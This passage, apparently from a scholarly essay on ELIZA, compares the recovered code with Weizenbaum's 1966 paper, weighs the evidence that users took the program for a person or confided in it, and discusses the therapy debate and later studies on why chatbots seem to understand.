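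The other failure came in response to "You are like my father in some ways." ELIZA replied "= DIT", printing the link as if it were an ordinary template. The recovered program follows a link only when the link replaces a whole set of rules, as in the entry for HOW.

The paper and the code differ in several other ways:

| | 1966 paper and script | Recovered program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords it remembers | all, in the keystack | only the highest-ranked |
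| NEWKEY | in 5 entries | absent |
| PRE | in 2 entries | absent |
| Link in place of a template | in 10 entries | absent |
| Changing the script | EDIT, which opens the CTSS text editor | commands built into ELIZA |

Thirteen entries in the published script, including I and YOU, need features the recovered program lacks, and some use more than one of these features. Most of these entries still work for many sentences, but "I like my job" would presumably get the reply NEWKEY.

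The published conversation depends on the missing features only at the two inputs that failed. It is therefore a good test of what the versions share, including ranks, patterns, the rotation of templates and the MEMORY rule. Weizenbaum's own code produced the printed reply about the boyfriend when given "Bullies". The conversation does not test the keystack, because no input reaches a second keyword.

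Even the opening is different with draft 100, which Weizenbaum was using at about the time of this code. In rupertl's instructions for running the program, in *eliza-ctss*, "Men are all alike" gets the reply DID YOU THINK THEY MIGHT NOT BE ALL ALIKE. The word ARE triggers this reply, so the draft evidently had no entry for ALIKE yet.

The restored program has also confirmed that a counter selects ELIZA's reply when an input contains a keyword but fits none of its patterns, a detail that isn't in the paper. In a mock interview by Lane and colleagues, the eighth input was "Anyone who has tried a LLM can see its potential". The script has the keyword CAN but no pattern that fits this sentence. ELIZA replied PLEASE CONTINUE, the script-error reply that the counter selects at an eighth input.

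### The teaching mode

A user of the recovered program can type a plus sign to interrupt the conversation. ELIZA responds PLEASE INSTRUCT ME and accepts seven commands:

| Command | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| ADD | adds a pattern and its templates to a keyword |
| APPEND | adds a template to an existing pattern |
| SUBST | replaces one template with another |
| TYPE | prints the rules for one keyword |
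| DISPLA | prints all the rules, including the MEMORY rule |
| RANK | changes a keyword's rank |
| START | returns to the conversation |

Users can add a rule during a conversation by typing an asterisk. Lane and colleagues used this to create the keyword HI. The pattern (HI ELIZA) had the reply HOW DO YOU DO, and (HI 0) had the template HELLO FROM 2. When they typed "hi there you fun program you", they got HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I, because ELIZA had swapped the pronouns as usual.

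The changes last only for the session unless the user saves them. When the user enters an empty input, ELIZA prompts for a number and writes the whole altered script to a file with that number. If the user gives no number, it prints the script on the typewriter.

Weizenbaum's paper describes none of these commands, only EDIT, which the recovered code doesn't have. Lane and colleagues think he abandoned the built-in commands because CTSS already had text editors. If so, users could still teach the published ELIZA, but by editing its script in a separate program.

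*Reading ELIZA* calls the built-in mode perhaps the most remarkable discovery in the code for its time, because it made programming part of the conversation. According to *The Mystery of ELIZA's Teachability*, the group knows of no later copy that kept it. Shrager told Bell that the mode meant ELIZA could learn after all, but this is true only in a narrow sense. The user had to write each rule in the script's notation, and had to quote an existing template as well to use APPEND or SUBST.

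### The crash on numbers

The recovered program can crash if the user types a number in digits, as in "you are 999 today". SLIP treats the number as a pointer, which is the address of another item in the computer's memory. ELIZA then tries to use whatever is stored at that address.

The group traced the fault to SLIP and the way ELIZA uses it, though it could conceivably be their own, since they wrote LETTER, a function that classifies digits. They found the fault only by running the program, and say it would have been very hard to spot by reading the code.

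The group decided not to fix the number fault. Shrager compared repairing it to "fixing a mis-stroke in the original Mona Lisa". They had already corrected the missing zero and written new functions, because ELIZA could not run without those changes. The number fault interrupts only some conversations, and repairing it would have meant changing the core code. Berry and Ciston (2025), in *Reconstructing ELIZA*, compare the choice with debates in architecture about restoring old buildings, and stress that restorers should document whatever they change.

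The decision makes sense for a historical object, and anyone who only wants to talk to ELIZA can use Hay's version. People in 1966 may or may not have had the same problem. The published conversation contains no numerals, and Weizenbaum could have fixed the fault by then. If he hadn't, a user might have crashed the program by giving an age.

### Which ELIZA?

Before the code turned up, Peter Millican, an Oxford philosopher who later joined the group, had written a teaching program called Elizabeth that could run the DOCTOR script. He noticed that the reply to "Bullies" uses the last of the four MEMORY templates, although Elizabeth would use the first. In 2020 he took this as evidence that Weizenbaum had "cheated" to make the conversation more impressive, and he reordered the templates in his own script to match. Hay objected that the paper says ELIZA picks the template "randomly", so the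 last one could have come up by chance. The hash function settled the matter. It always selects the fourth template for a remark that ends in "here", so the discrepancy came from a difference between ELIZA and Elizabeth.

A similar problem affects the famous conversation between "ELIZA" and PARRY, a program Colby wrote to imitate a paranoid patient. They conversed over the ARPANET, and Bell describes PARRY's partner as ELIZA at MIT. But Weizenbaum's machine was never on that network, so PARRY must have been talking to a copy. The transcript is good evidence of how that copy behaved, but not of how the original would have replied.

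Hay's copy of ELIZA is a reasonable basis for claims about the 1966 program's replies. In 2026 Steev Goodwin presented another copy, a line-by-line translation of the recovered code into JavaScript. The BASIC version and its descendants are much weaker evidence, because Weizenbaum's program might have handled a sentence that one of them can't.

The code of the 1966 program and its successors is still missing, although *Reading ELIZA* lists several later scripts that survive, including ARITHM, FIGURE and SPACKS. Berry and colleagues suspect that later versions of the program may be on CTSS backup tapes, but no one has located any.

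## Who took ELIZA for a person, and how good is the evidence?

A faithful copy of ELIZA can reproduce its 1966 replies, but not how users interpreted them. People often conflate two common claims about those users: that some believed a human was answering, and that some confided in ELIZA even though they knew it was a machine. Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other, since a user could mistake the program for a colleague without telling it anything personal.

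The evidence is also uneven. Most of what people now repeat about ELIZA's users is anecdote, meaning a single incident that someone retold. Some of the evidence is observation by people who noticed something about several users but didn't count them or follow a set procedure, and very little comes from experiments.

### Users who thought a person was replying

The earliest evidence that people took ELIZA for a person is one sentence in the 1966 paper. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA, with the script it had then, was not human. He called this a striking form of Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. He then asked what experimental design would make the test "more nearly rigorous and airtight", so he clearly didn't regard what he had seen as a proper experiment.

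Weizenbaum's remark is weak evidence. He recorded the observation at the time, which counts in its favor, but he didn't say how many subjects he meant, how long they talked, or what he had told them beforehand. "Hard to convince" suggests that someone told these people they were talking to a program and they refused to believe it. They may have thought the replies were too good for a computer.

They may also have suspected a trick, which wasn't a silly idea. In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry describes the press demonstration of a check-processing system that Weizenbaum had worked on at General Electric. The system wasn't fully working, so a programmer hid in a back room to cover its faults, and the reporters suspected nothing. A user who thought Weizenbaum had hidden someone at another typewriter would have believed that a human was replying, but perhaps because of their assumptions about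 computers rather than because ELIZA's conversation was convincing.

The clearest case of someone mistaking the program for a person happened at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company where Cosell wrote his Lisp version. Bobrow, who had written STUDENT, also worked there and described the incident in an undated typescript called *A Turing Test Passed*. At about nine one Saturday morning, a vice president in charge of selling the company's Telcomp computing service came in, hoping to use the PDP-1 computer for a demonstration. A programmer had just got a Lisp version of DOCTOR running and had left a note on the teletype, the typewriter connected to the computer, asking people to type all messages there and end them with a period. The vice president took the note to mean that this teletype was linked to the one in Bobrow's home.

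He asked whether the thing was working, and the program asked why he wanted to know. When he said he might be able to make some more sales, it asked why he wasn't sure. He typed that his "perspective customers", meaning prospective ones, had never seen the system demonstrated, and it asked whether this meant very much to him. He said this was ridiculous, then asked if there was any reason he couldn't use the computer. It asked to hear more about his "perspective customers".

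Finally the vice president typed a telephone number and told the program to call him, but he left out the period, so it went on waiting for the end of his message. Infuriated by the silence, he telephoned Bobrow, woke him, and asked, "Why are you being so snotty to me?" Bobrow asked what he meant. The vice president read him the whole exchange, and Bobrow could only laugh. It took some time to persuade the vice president that he had been typing to the computer.

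This is an anecdote, but it is good evidence because it comes from one of the two people on the telephone, it includes the dialogue, and the angry call shows what the vice president believed. It doesn't show whether people confided in the program, because he confided nothing.

The incident is also weak evidence that the program was convincing. The vice president was sure that he was writing to Bobrow before he typed a word. He noticed that the replies were odd but blamed Bobrow's manners. The program had even repeated his misspelling, which may well have looked like mockery. The typescript calls the incident one of the first times a computer was known to have passed Turing's test, but unlike a judge in that test, the vice president did not know that a machine might be replying and was not trying to find out.

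The program was also not Weizenbaum's own. His published DOCTOR script would have replied DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU to the question about using the computer, because it ranks COMPUTER above every other keyword. That reply might have revealed that he was talking to a program, or it might have made him even angrier.

### The hospital experiment

Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, ran an experiment with ELIZA and described it in two papers in the *Journal of Psychiatric Research* in 1967. Quarton was the first author of the paper on the computer as a research tool, and McGuire was the first author of the paper on using it to study conversation between two people. The researchers apparently ran Weizenbaum's original program with a slightly modified script called YAPYAP.

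Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who studied how people make sense of one another in everyday talk, worked with the hospital's researchers in 1967 and 1968. Printouts of their subjects' conversations with ELIZA turned up in his archive. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, these are the only known conversations between real people and the original program. That makes them better evidence of how people typed to ELIZA than the famous transcript, whose human lines Weizenbaum revised.

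Berry and Ciston quote an exchange from McGuire's paper between the program and a depressed subject. When the program prompts for more, the subject explains that the feelings usually start on the way to work, and the program replies "Could you elaborate a little bit." The subject begins "Well, it just happens that" and stops. Neither of the program's replies contains any of the subject's words. DOCTOR would have repeated some of them, so results from this script might not hold for DOCTOR.

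Neither Berry and Ciston nor the website gives the number of subjects, what the researchers told them about their partner, or how many thought they had been talking to a person. Anyone who cites the experiment as proof that ELIZA fooled people needs those details, and the instructions matter as much as the count. If the researchers didn't mention a computer, many subjects in 1967 would have assumed that a person was typing, as the vice president did. If the researchers warned them that a machine might be replying, subjects who still thought they were talking to a person would be much stronger evidence that ELIZA was convincing. A fair test would also need a second group with a real person at the other typewriter, since some subjects might take a terse human for a machine.

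Garfinkel knew about part of this problem before he joined the group. In a 1966 grant proposal, he listed conditions that a researcher could vary, including the user's instructions and whether the user believed the partner was a human or a machine.

The one real experiment shows that people kept up a typed conversation with ELIZA under controlled conditions, and that at least one of them typed about feeling depressed. Without the missing figures, it can't support a statement such as "most users thought it was human". The evidence that people took ELIZA for a person therefore comes from Weizenbaum's subjects, whose number he didn't give, and one irritated salesman. They show that it happened, but not how often.

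### The secretary

The best-known story about ELIZA's users concerns the second claim. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program over a long period, one day asked to talk with it. She typed a few sentences while he watched, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

He told the story again in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and later aloud, in a recording that the podcast 99% Invisible broadcast. The three versions agree on the main event but differ in the details:

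| | 1967 paper | 1976 book | Recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who suggested it | she did | not stated | he did |
| What he was doing | watching her type | not stated | looking over her shoulder |
| When she asked him to leave | after a few sentences | after a few interchanges | after two or three interchanges |

The 1967 version is the most trustworthy because Weizenbaum wrote it within a few years of the event. The most important difference between the versions is who suggested the conversation. Asking to use the program would show that the woman already had some interest in it, but if her boss suggested it, she may only have been obliging him.

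Weizenbaum also used the story to make different points. In 1967 he thought it was evidence that the program had succeeded in maintaining an illusion of understanding. In 1976 he used it as an example of how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the computer. His account of what his secretary knew also changed slightly. In the 1967 paper, he wrote that "of course" she knew she was talking to a machine. In the 1976 book, he wrote that she had watched him work on ELIZA for many months and "therefore surely knew" it was a program, which is a safe inference.

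The secretary's story can't support the claim that users took ELIZA for a person, because it only has a point if she knew she was talking to a program. Writers still often describe her as someone ELIZA fooled. Some retellings also add to the story. IEEE Spectrum says she insisted that Weizenbaum leave, but he reported only a polite question.

The story is only indirect evidence even that she confided in ELIZA. Nobody has published what she typed after the door closed, and Weizenbaum presumably never knew. She may have had something intimate to say, but many people dislike having their boss read over their shoulder, whatever they are writing, and a session with ELIZA also left a printed record.

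The secretary may also have been playing a role. Weizenbaum wrote in the same 1967 paper that he told first-time users of DOCTOR to get into "a role-playing frame of mind". They were to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. He added that the program's replies got worse remarkably quickly when someone did. If the secretary had those instructions, asking a bystander to leave the room would have been part of playing the patient, but he doesn't mention whether she had them. The story is good evidence that she wanted privacy, but it only hints at why.

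### The "young lady" and the missing name

Many later writers have treated the secretary and the woman who types "Men are all alike" in the published conversation as the same person. Berry and Ciston trace the confusion to the 1976 book, in which the conversation appears on page 3 and the secretary on page 6. Weizenbaum never said they were the same person. He called the person in the transcript a "user" in both of his papers, and a "patient" and a "young lady" in the book. A 1965 article in the *Harvard Review* had called her a "distraught young lady".

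Combining the secretary's story with the transcript makes the evidence look better than it is, because the transcript then appears to show what she typed in private. But Weizenbaum reworked the woman's lines over several months, so they aren't a record of anyone confiding in ELIZA. If they had been the secretary's private troubles, he would also have had to get the printout after she sent him away, and then publish it.

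One piece of testimony does point toward a single woman. A person who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told Berry and Ciston's group that his secretary had introduced them to ELIZA during a visit to MIT. This person claimed that the secretary was the original "young lady" and remembered Weizenbaum joking about her use of the system. The testimony doesn't settle the question, because it relies on the memory of a joke made about twenty years after the transcript.

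No published account of the secretary's story names her. In March 2023 Willard McCarty, an emeritus professor at King's College London, posted a message titled *Weizenbaum's secretary* to an online discussion group. He asked readers to look for her name if they happened to be in MIT's archive, explaining that he thought what she had done was highly significant. A year later, Berry and Ciston published lists of Project MAC's support staff from the years when Weizenbaum was working on ELIZA. They marked three people as having been there for most or all of that period, but they had no proof that any of them was his secretary.

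Their group had wondered whether the women in Weizenbaum's stories were fictional, or composites of several users. He liked to set up a deception and then reveal it, and at the time they had found no independent trace of either woman. They still accepted that the secretary had used ELIZA. In August 2024 they added that they now believed they knew her name "with a high degree of certainty" and were discussing how to acknowledge her. If they are right, the secretary was a real person, but Weizenbaum's account is still the only evidence of what she did.

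### Other people who wanted privacy

In the 1976 book, Weizenbaum also described users other than the secretary. He wrote that he was startled by how quickly people talking with DOCTOR became emotionally involved and how "unequivocally they anthropomorphized it". He recalled that when he suggested setting up the system so he could examine all the conversations people had with it overnight, they accused him of proposing to spy on their most intimate thoughts.

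This observation involves several people, so it is better evidence than the secretary's story, even though Weizenbaum published it about ten years later. It also suggests that people were typing things they considered private, whether or not anyone had asked them to play a role. Weizenbaum took it as "clear evidence" that they were addressing the computer as if it were a person, but the incident doesn't establish that. The users objected to a human reading what they had typed. People object to that with diaries too, and they don't think a diary understands them.

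According to IEEE Spectrum, Weizenbaum invited students and colleagues into his office to try ELIZA, many of them confessed problems in their lives and relationships, and their sense of intimacy persisted after he explained how the program worked. This would be excellent evidence for the second claim, since it would rule out ignorance of how the program worked as the cause. But the article gives no source for these details, and neither the 1967 paper nor the passages usually quoted from the book describe people confiding in ELIZA after he had explained it to them.

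Not everyone became involved. Barnett, the programmer at the contractor SDC who remembered ELIZA arriving there, recalled in a 2014 note that his group let visiting spouses use it so they wouldn't interrupt work at night, and that the visitors found it amusing. This too is an anecdote, but it is a reminder that people who were merely entertained gave others little reason to tell stories about them.

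The evidence supports a modest form of the second claim better than it supports the first. Several people at MIT knew that ELIZA was a program, typed things into it that they considered private, and resented the idea of anyone reading them. Weizenbaum's recollections don't establish how many people did this, how much they revealed, or whether they felt understood.

### Should such a program treat patients?

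Some psychiatrists saw a use for users' willingness to talk. In 1966 Colby, the Stanford psychiatrist, published "A Computer Method of Psychotherapy" with James Watt and John Gilbert. They had written their own conversational program, which they thought needed more work before clinical use. But if the method proved beneficial, they argued, hospitals short of therapists could adopt it, and a single time-shared computer might handle several hundred patients an hour. Therapists would help design and run the system, and would no longer be limited to one patient at a time.

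Colby's reason was the shortage of therapists. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, he knew from working in a big state psychiatric hospital that many patients couldn't expect even one session a month with a therapist. A program would be cheaper than a therapist, and people might speak to it more freely. The astronomer Carl Sagan later imagined a network of psychotherapeutic computer terminals in cities.

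Weizenbaum's first published response was mild. In the 1967 paper, he wrote that psychotherapy wasn't his field and that he didn't intend to pursue the therapeutic side of his work, though it might conceivably lead to something. He noted that Colby wanted to use conversational programs with real patients. He didn't object to that goal, but predicted that unsolved technical problems would delay it for "a very long time".

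Weizenbaum was under some pressure by then. In a 1972 interview with McCorduck, which Berry and Ciston quote, he called many of the psychiatrists he had met "instant converts". So many of them in the Cambridge area had urged him to develop ELIZA for psychiatry that he felt bombarded. Quarton and his colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital were more cautious, and Weizenbaum was grateful to them for helping him guard against the enthusiasts.

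Barnett remembered something similar at SDC, where an article in *Playboy* brought calls from therapists who wanted to contribute their expertise. The company prepared a standard letter and a telephone script to put them off. But when two psychology professors from UCLA came to see DOCTOR, they both laughed, and one said it was perfect for showing students how not to do this kind of therapy. Both anecdotes come from Barnett and describe opposite reactions, so they don't show what most therapists thought.

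By 1976 Weizenbaum's objection was moral. *Computer Power and Human Reason* begins with three reactions to ELIZA that had shocked him. Psychiatrists believed that DOCTOR could grow into an almost automatic form of therapy, users became attached to it, and many people thought it had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. He asked how psychiatrists must see their own work with patients if they thought the simplest mechanical parody of one interviewing technique captured anything essential about it. He thought that a person could help someone with emotional problems only by sharing in their experience of those problems and recognizing it from his own.

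Weizenbaum's larger argument in the book is that modern societies had come to confuse judgment with calculation, and that computers had strengthened this habit without creating it. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the American policymakers she was criticizing "did not judge; they calculated". He thought that people who equate reason with calculation start to see themselves as machines, and then find it natural to give a machine the work of a judge or a therapist.

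In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes at length, Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, if only in the sense that they can flip coins in very sophisticated ways, and that some of those decisions might even be correct. But he argued that computers ought not to have such tasks, because they would decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In 1972 he had raised a related worry, that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", so the people affected have no one to argue with.

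This is a large change from 1967. Solving the technical problems would answer a technical objection, but this one would apply just as much to a program that worked well. It was not a complete reversal, because Weizenbaum had already observed in the 1966 paper how easily ELIZA created an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgment that deserved to be believed, and had added that "a certain danger lurks there." In his papers from that time he sounds more intrigued than alarmed, and as late as 1967 he was still calling DOCTOR "certainly fun", although Smithsonian magazine describes him as alarmed by the users who wouldn't believe that ELIZA wasn't human.

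Colby and Weizenbaum disagreed first about what therapy is. Colby's group described a therapist as someone who processes information and makes decisions by rules that serve the goals of treatment. If that is right, a program with good enough rules could do at least part of the job, and a clinical trial could test whether it helps. Weizenbaum thought the helper has to share in the patient's experience, in which case no improvement in the rules would make a program a therapist.

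Weizenbaum and Colby also compared the program with different things. Weizenbaum compared it with a human therapist who understands the patient. Colby's patients waited a month to see such a therapist, if they saw one at all, so for most of that month the alternative was no treatment. The objection about empathy is weaker when the alternative is no treatment, because a patient might get some benefit from a program that isn't a therapist in Weizenbaum's sense. The objection about responsibility is just as strong, because patients in a crowded hospital still need a person who is responsible for their treatment.

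The stories about ELIZA's users don't provide much evidence for either side. A secretary's wish to be alone with the program doesn't show that it helped her, so her story isn't evidence that computer therapy works. Weizenbaum's position on what computers ought to do doesn't depend on her story either. But his remark about "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" is a factual claim, and it needs better evidence than he gave. The secretary knew she was using a program, and the people who objected to his overnight records were worried that he would read their conversations.

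Colby accepted that the early programs were poor, but not that the aim was wrong. By 1973 he was writing that workers in artificial intelligence were well aware of the limitations of these programs, including his own from 1966. According to 99% Invisible, he later developed an interactive program called *Overcoming Depression*, while Weizenbaum argued that no one should automate work that calls for human compassion.

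## Why did so simple a program seem to understand?

Weizenbaum blamed the users' reactions on "delusional thinking". Later writers called them the ELIZA effect, a term that usually means people's tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has. Writers have offered at least four explanations: the role of a therapist excused ELIZA's lack of knowledge, users worked hard to make sense of its replies, the wording of the replies made this easier, and people saw what they expected to see. The second explanation has the best evidence, which comes from an experiment that didn't use a computer.

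### What the term means

In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term "the Eliza effect" for the mistake of finding far more understanding in a computer's words than is there. In a passage quoted in *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023), he wrote that "the most superficial of syntactic tricks" had convinced some users that ELIZA understood everything they said and even sympathized with them. He compared the effect to a virus that keeps mutating, because it returned with each new kind of program however much people wrote about it.

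Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who watched many people use ELIZA, emphasized that they helped it seem human. They knew that the program didn't understand them, but they phrased their remarks in ways they thought would get a lifelike reply, which is closer to playing a game than to making a mistake. The popular meaning of "ELIZA effect" is looser. Smithsonian magazine defines it as projecting human qualities onto a machine, which would include getting angry at a printer, and applies it to the secretary who wanted privacy.

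In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Critics called this the ELIZA effect, and the case fits Hofstadter's meaning of the term. Lemoine evidently wasn't pretending, since he made the claim in public. In the interview he published as evidence, he asked LaMDA whether ELIZA was a person. LaMDA answered that ELIZA was just a collection of keywords, whereas LaMDA itself used language "with understanding and intelligence".

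### Why a therapist?

Weizenbaum used an example to explain why he had ELIZA play a psychiatrist. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient makes this assumption himself, and that it helps him feel heard whether or not it is true.

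Weizenbaum later gave McCorduck a similar example, which Shrager quotes. A psychiatrist who asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco doesn't seem ignorant, because he wants to hear what the patient has to say about it. Giving ELIZA this role meant Weizenbaum didn't have to store facts about the world in the computer.

Therapists who follow Carl Rogers also avoid directing the client and often restate what the client has just said. DOCTOR's first reply to the sentence about the boat would be YOU SAY YOU WENT FOR A LONG BOAT RIDE, which would be odd from a travel agent but is ordinary Rogerian technique. Eisenmann and colleagues add that a therapist is expected to ask the questions, evade the client's and reveal nothing personal, so even WE WERE DISCUSSING YOU - NOT ME fits the role.

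The vice president unintentionally tested this explanation. He found the program snotty because he took its replies for a colleague's, whereas a patient would hardly have minded being asked why he wanted to know something. Even so, he didn't suspect a machine. The therapist's role therefore helps explain why ELIZA's evasions seemed attentive instead of rude, but people could assume there was a mind behind them without it.

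### Two students and the same nine answers

Weizenbaum thought users supplied most of what made the therapist convincing. In his account, a speaker assumes his partner has background knowledge, insight and reasoning, and interprets the replies accordingly. An odd reply can improve his opinion of the partner, because he has to think of a cleverer reason for it. He decides that the partner is "not, after all, as smart as I thought he was" only when the excuses become too many or contradict each other. Weizenbaum gave no evidence for this account, but Harold Garfinkel, the sociologist who later worked with the hospital's ELIZA researchers, already had some.

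In *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, written for a congress in 1959, Garfinkel (2019) described an experiment with ten undergraduates. He told them that a psychiatry department was exploring new ways to give people advice. Each student described a personal problem over an intercom to a "student counselor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded his thoughts about it. The counselor was an experimenter who read the answers from a list that Garfinkel had prepared with a table of random numbers.

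Garfinkel printed two of the sessions in full. One student was Jewish and was dating a girl who wasn't, which his father seemed to dislike. The other was doing badly in physics. Their first nine answers were the same:

| Answer | The first student's question | The second student's question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Should I continue dating her? | Should I change my major? |
| Yes | Should I discuss it further with Dad? | Could I get a physics degree, given that I must take nuclear physics? |
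| Yes | Should I still date her if Dad only pretends to approve? | Could I improve my study habits? |
| Yes | Should Mother have a serious talk with him? | Do I have enough incentive to get the degree? |
| No | Should I tell her about the trouble at home? | Could I study successfully at home? |
| No | If we marry, should I ask her to convert? | Should I study at school every evening? |
| Yes | Should we bring up our children in a neutral religion? | Should I study in the campus library? |
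| No | Should we move away from our parents? | Can I develop good enough study habits? |
| No | Should we tell the children about our difference, or not? | Will I still get a physics degree? |

Both students received contradictory advice. The first was told to stop dating the girl and, two questions later, to keep dating her. He was surprised, and suggested that the counselor didn't know what his father was like. The second was told that he could improve his study habits and then that he couldn't. He accepted the later answer without mentioning the earlier one, and asked whether he should leave school. The next random answer was yes, and he concluded that it was "rather foolish" to keep working toward a degree.

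The first student's ninth question offered two alternatives, so the counselor's "no" didn't answer it. The student still agreed with the answer, explaining that the children should be told because they would find out anyway. He decided which question the counselor was answering only after he heard the answer. In his summary, he said the conversation had been one-sided "because I was doing it all", but also that the answers were what he would have expected "from someone who fully understood the situation".

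None of the ten students had trouble getting through the session. They often heard the counselor's yes or no as a full statement of the idea in their question. After a "no," the physics student reported, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." When answers conflicted, the students supposed that the counselor had learned more or changed his mind, or that they had phrased the question badly. Some suspected a trick, but the suspicion faded if the next answers made sense, particularly if they agreed with what the student already wanted to do. Garfinkel called this the documentary method, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. People treat each remark as a sign of an underlying pattern, and they use that pattern to interpret the remark.

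This strongly supports Weizenbaum's account, because the counselor's answers had even less to do with the students' problems than ELIZA's replies have with what its users type. However, the experiment was small, and Garfinkel described what was typical without counting how often it happened. The format also made the answers easier to make sense of, since "yes" and "no" are both possible answers to nearly every question the students could ask. The most important limitation is that the students believed a person was advising them, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have worked as hard to make sense of a machine's answers.

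### Garfinkel at the computer

According to Eisenmann and colleagues, Garfinkel had been running experiments with random answers since 1946, and he saw an advantage in ELIZA because researchers could read its rules and users couldn't. A researcher could then separate what the program contributed to a conversation from what the user added.

In March 1968 Garfinkel discussed ELIZA with hospital researchers. Weizenbaum had said the program held no mystery once its functions were explained. Garfinkel agreed, but he thought the functions were the wrong place to look for an explanation of what ELIZA was doing. ELIZA supplied only half of each exchange, he argued, so researchers also had to consider the person typing to it, whom he called "the other violinist".

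The next year he moved on to LYRIC, a computer teaching program, at the University of California, Los Angeles. He thought people's habits of making sense became visible when something went wrong, so he and a student, William Korn, wrote LYRIC scripts meant to cause trouble. One script, GABBER, answered sentences containing "my" with "Your what?" Two others, PERM01 and PERM02, added random variation so that nobody could predict the replies. In one session Korn typed the words of a Beatles song until LYRIC responded that it had to return control to its supervisor. Another session, which ended with the message MACHINE DOWN, consists mostly of "Uh" and "Um" followed by rows of dots.

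Garfinkel could have used PERM01 and PERM02 to repeat the counseling experiment with a computer in place of the counselor. But his archive holds only fifteen LYRIC runs, and the work apparently stopped because he didn't get a grant. Those runs were trials in which he and Korn tried to break the program, so they can't show how an ordinary user would respond to it. The evidence for his explanation still comes mainly from the experiments with people.

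Eisenmann and colleagues also attribute a stronger claim to Garfinkel, that the extra work ELIZA required made users more invested in the conversation and more satisfied with it. The 1959 experiment can't support this because all ten students got random answers, leaving no comparison group. One student said that the last answer he received left him "somewhat unhappy".

Garfinkel disagreed with Weizenbaum about whether users were deluded. He thought people always produce meaning together, turn by turn, and that ELIZA's users were doing this competently with an unusual partner. He had argued the same way about witches in 1964, saying that a sociologist should explain how people make witches real to one another rather than correct them. But a user can do this competently and still believe something false, such as that the program knows what a boyfriend is. Garfinkel's account explains how a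 user reaches that belief, but Weizenbaum was concerned with whether it was true.

### What the wording adds

If people can find good advice in "yes" and "no", a program can seem to understand without echoing the user's words as ELIZA did. The hospital's depressed subject kept typing without any echoes. But echoes can make it easier for the user to find meaning in a reply. YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE contains details that could only have come from the user, so it looks like a reply to her in particular. Swapping the pronouns also helps, because MY BOYFRIEND MADE ME COME HERE would sound as if the program were just repeating her words or talking about its own boyfriend.

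Varied replies also help ELIZA seem to understand. In his 1962 article on gomoku, which Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum admired how a simple strategy could "create and maintain a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". Four years later he described ELIZA in nearly the same words, but the illusion was now of understanding. DOCTOR's stock remark I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY is especially well chosen, because it implies that the program has missed only a little and understood the rest.

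Recent experiments have varied chatbots' wording. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly young, held more than 2,000 exchanges with a version of Google's Gemini, which they all knew was an AI. For about half the participants, the researchers told Gemini to be more or less warm and more or less competent. Participants rated it 1.3 points more human on a seven-point scale at the warmest setting than at the coldest. Competence made no clear difference to those ratings, but it raised trust by 2.3 points.

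The other participants talked to versions that showed different amounts of empathy. Recognizing the user's feelings and appearing to share them each made the chatbot seem more human, by 0.4 to 0.5 points. In every case the medium setting worked about as well as the maximum, so a little warmth was enough. DOCTOR shows some warmth in lines such as I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites a related finding by Kang and colleagues that chatbot replies seemed more conscious to people when they contained reflections on the system's own thinking or expressions of its own emotions. DOCTOR did both in a simple way when it apologized for its imperfect understanding and said it was sorry that the user was depressed.

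These studies support the idea that tone can make a program seem more like a person without making it more capable. They don't test echoes or pronouns, and seeming human isn't the same as seeming to understand. A researcher could easily test ELIZA directly by deleting the pronoun replacements from a copy of the script, adjusting the patterns to match, and seeing whether users' opinions changed.

### What people expected

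The vice president was misled in large part because he expected Bobrow to answer. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) tested a subtler kind of expectation in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. They asked 310 people to talk for about half an hour with an AI companion for mental health and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the program had no motives, another that it cared about its users, and a third that it would try to manipulate them. About half of each group talked to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA.

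Pataranutaporn and colleagues published the average ratings, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree":

| The program … | ELIZA: no motives | ELIZA: manipulative | ELIZA: caring | GPT-3: no motives | GPT-3: manipulative | GPT-3: caring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is trustworthy | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| is empathetic | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
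| seemed human | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| often made no sense | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

With GPT-3, the description clearly affected trust and perceived empathy, but not equally in both directions. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, fewer than half of the people warned about manipulation believed the program was malicious.

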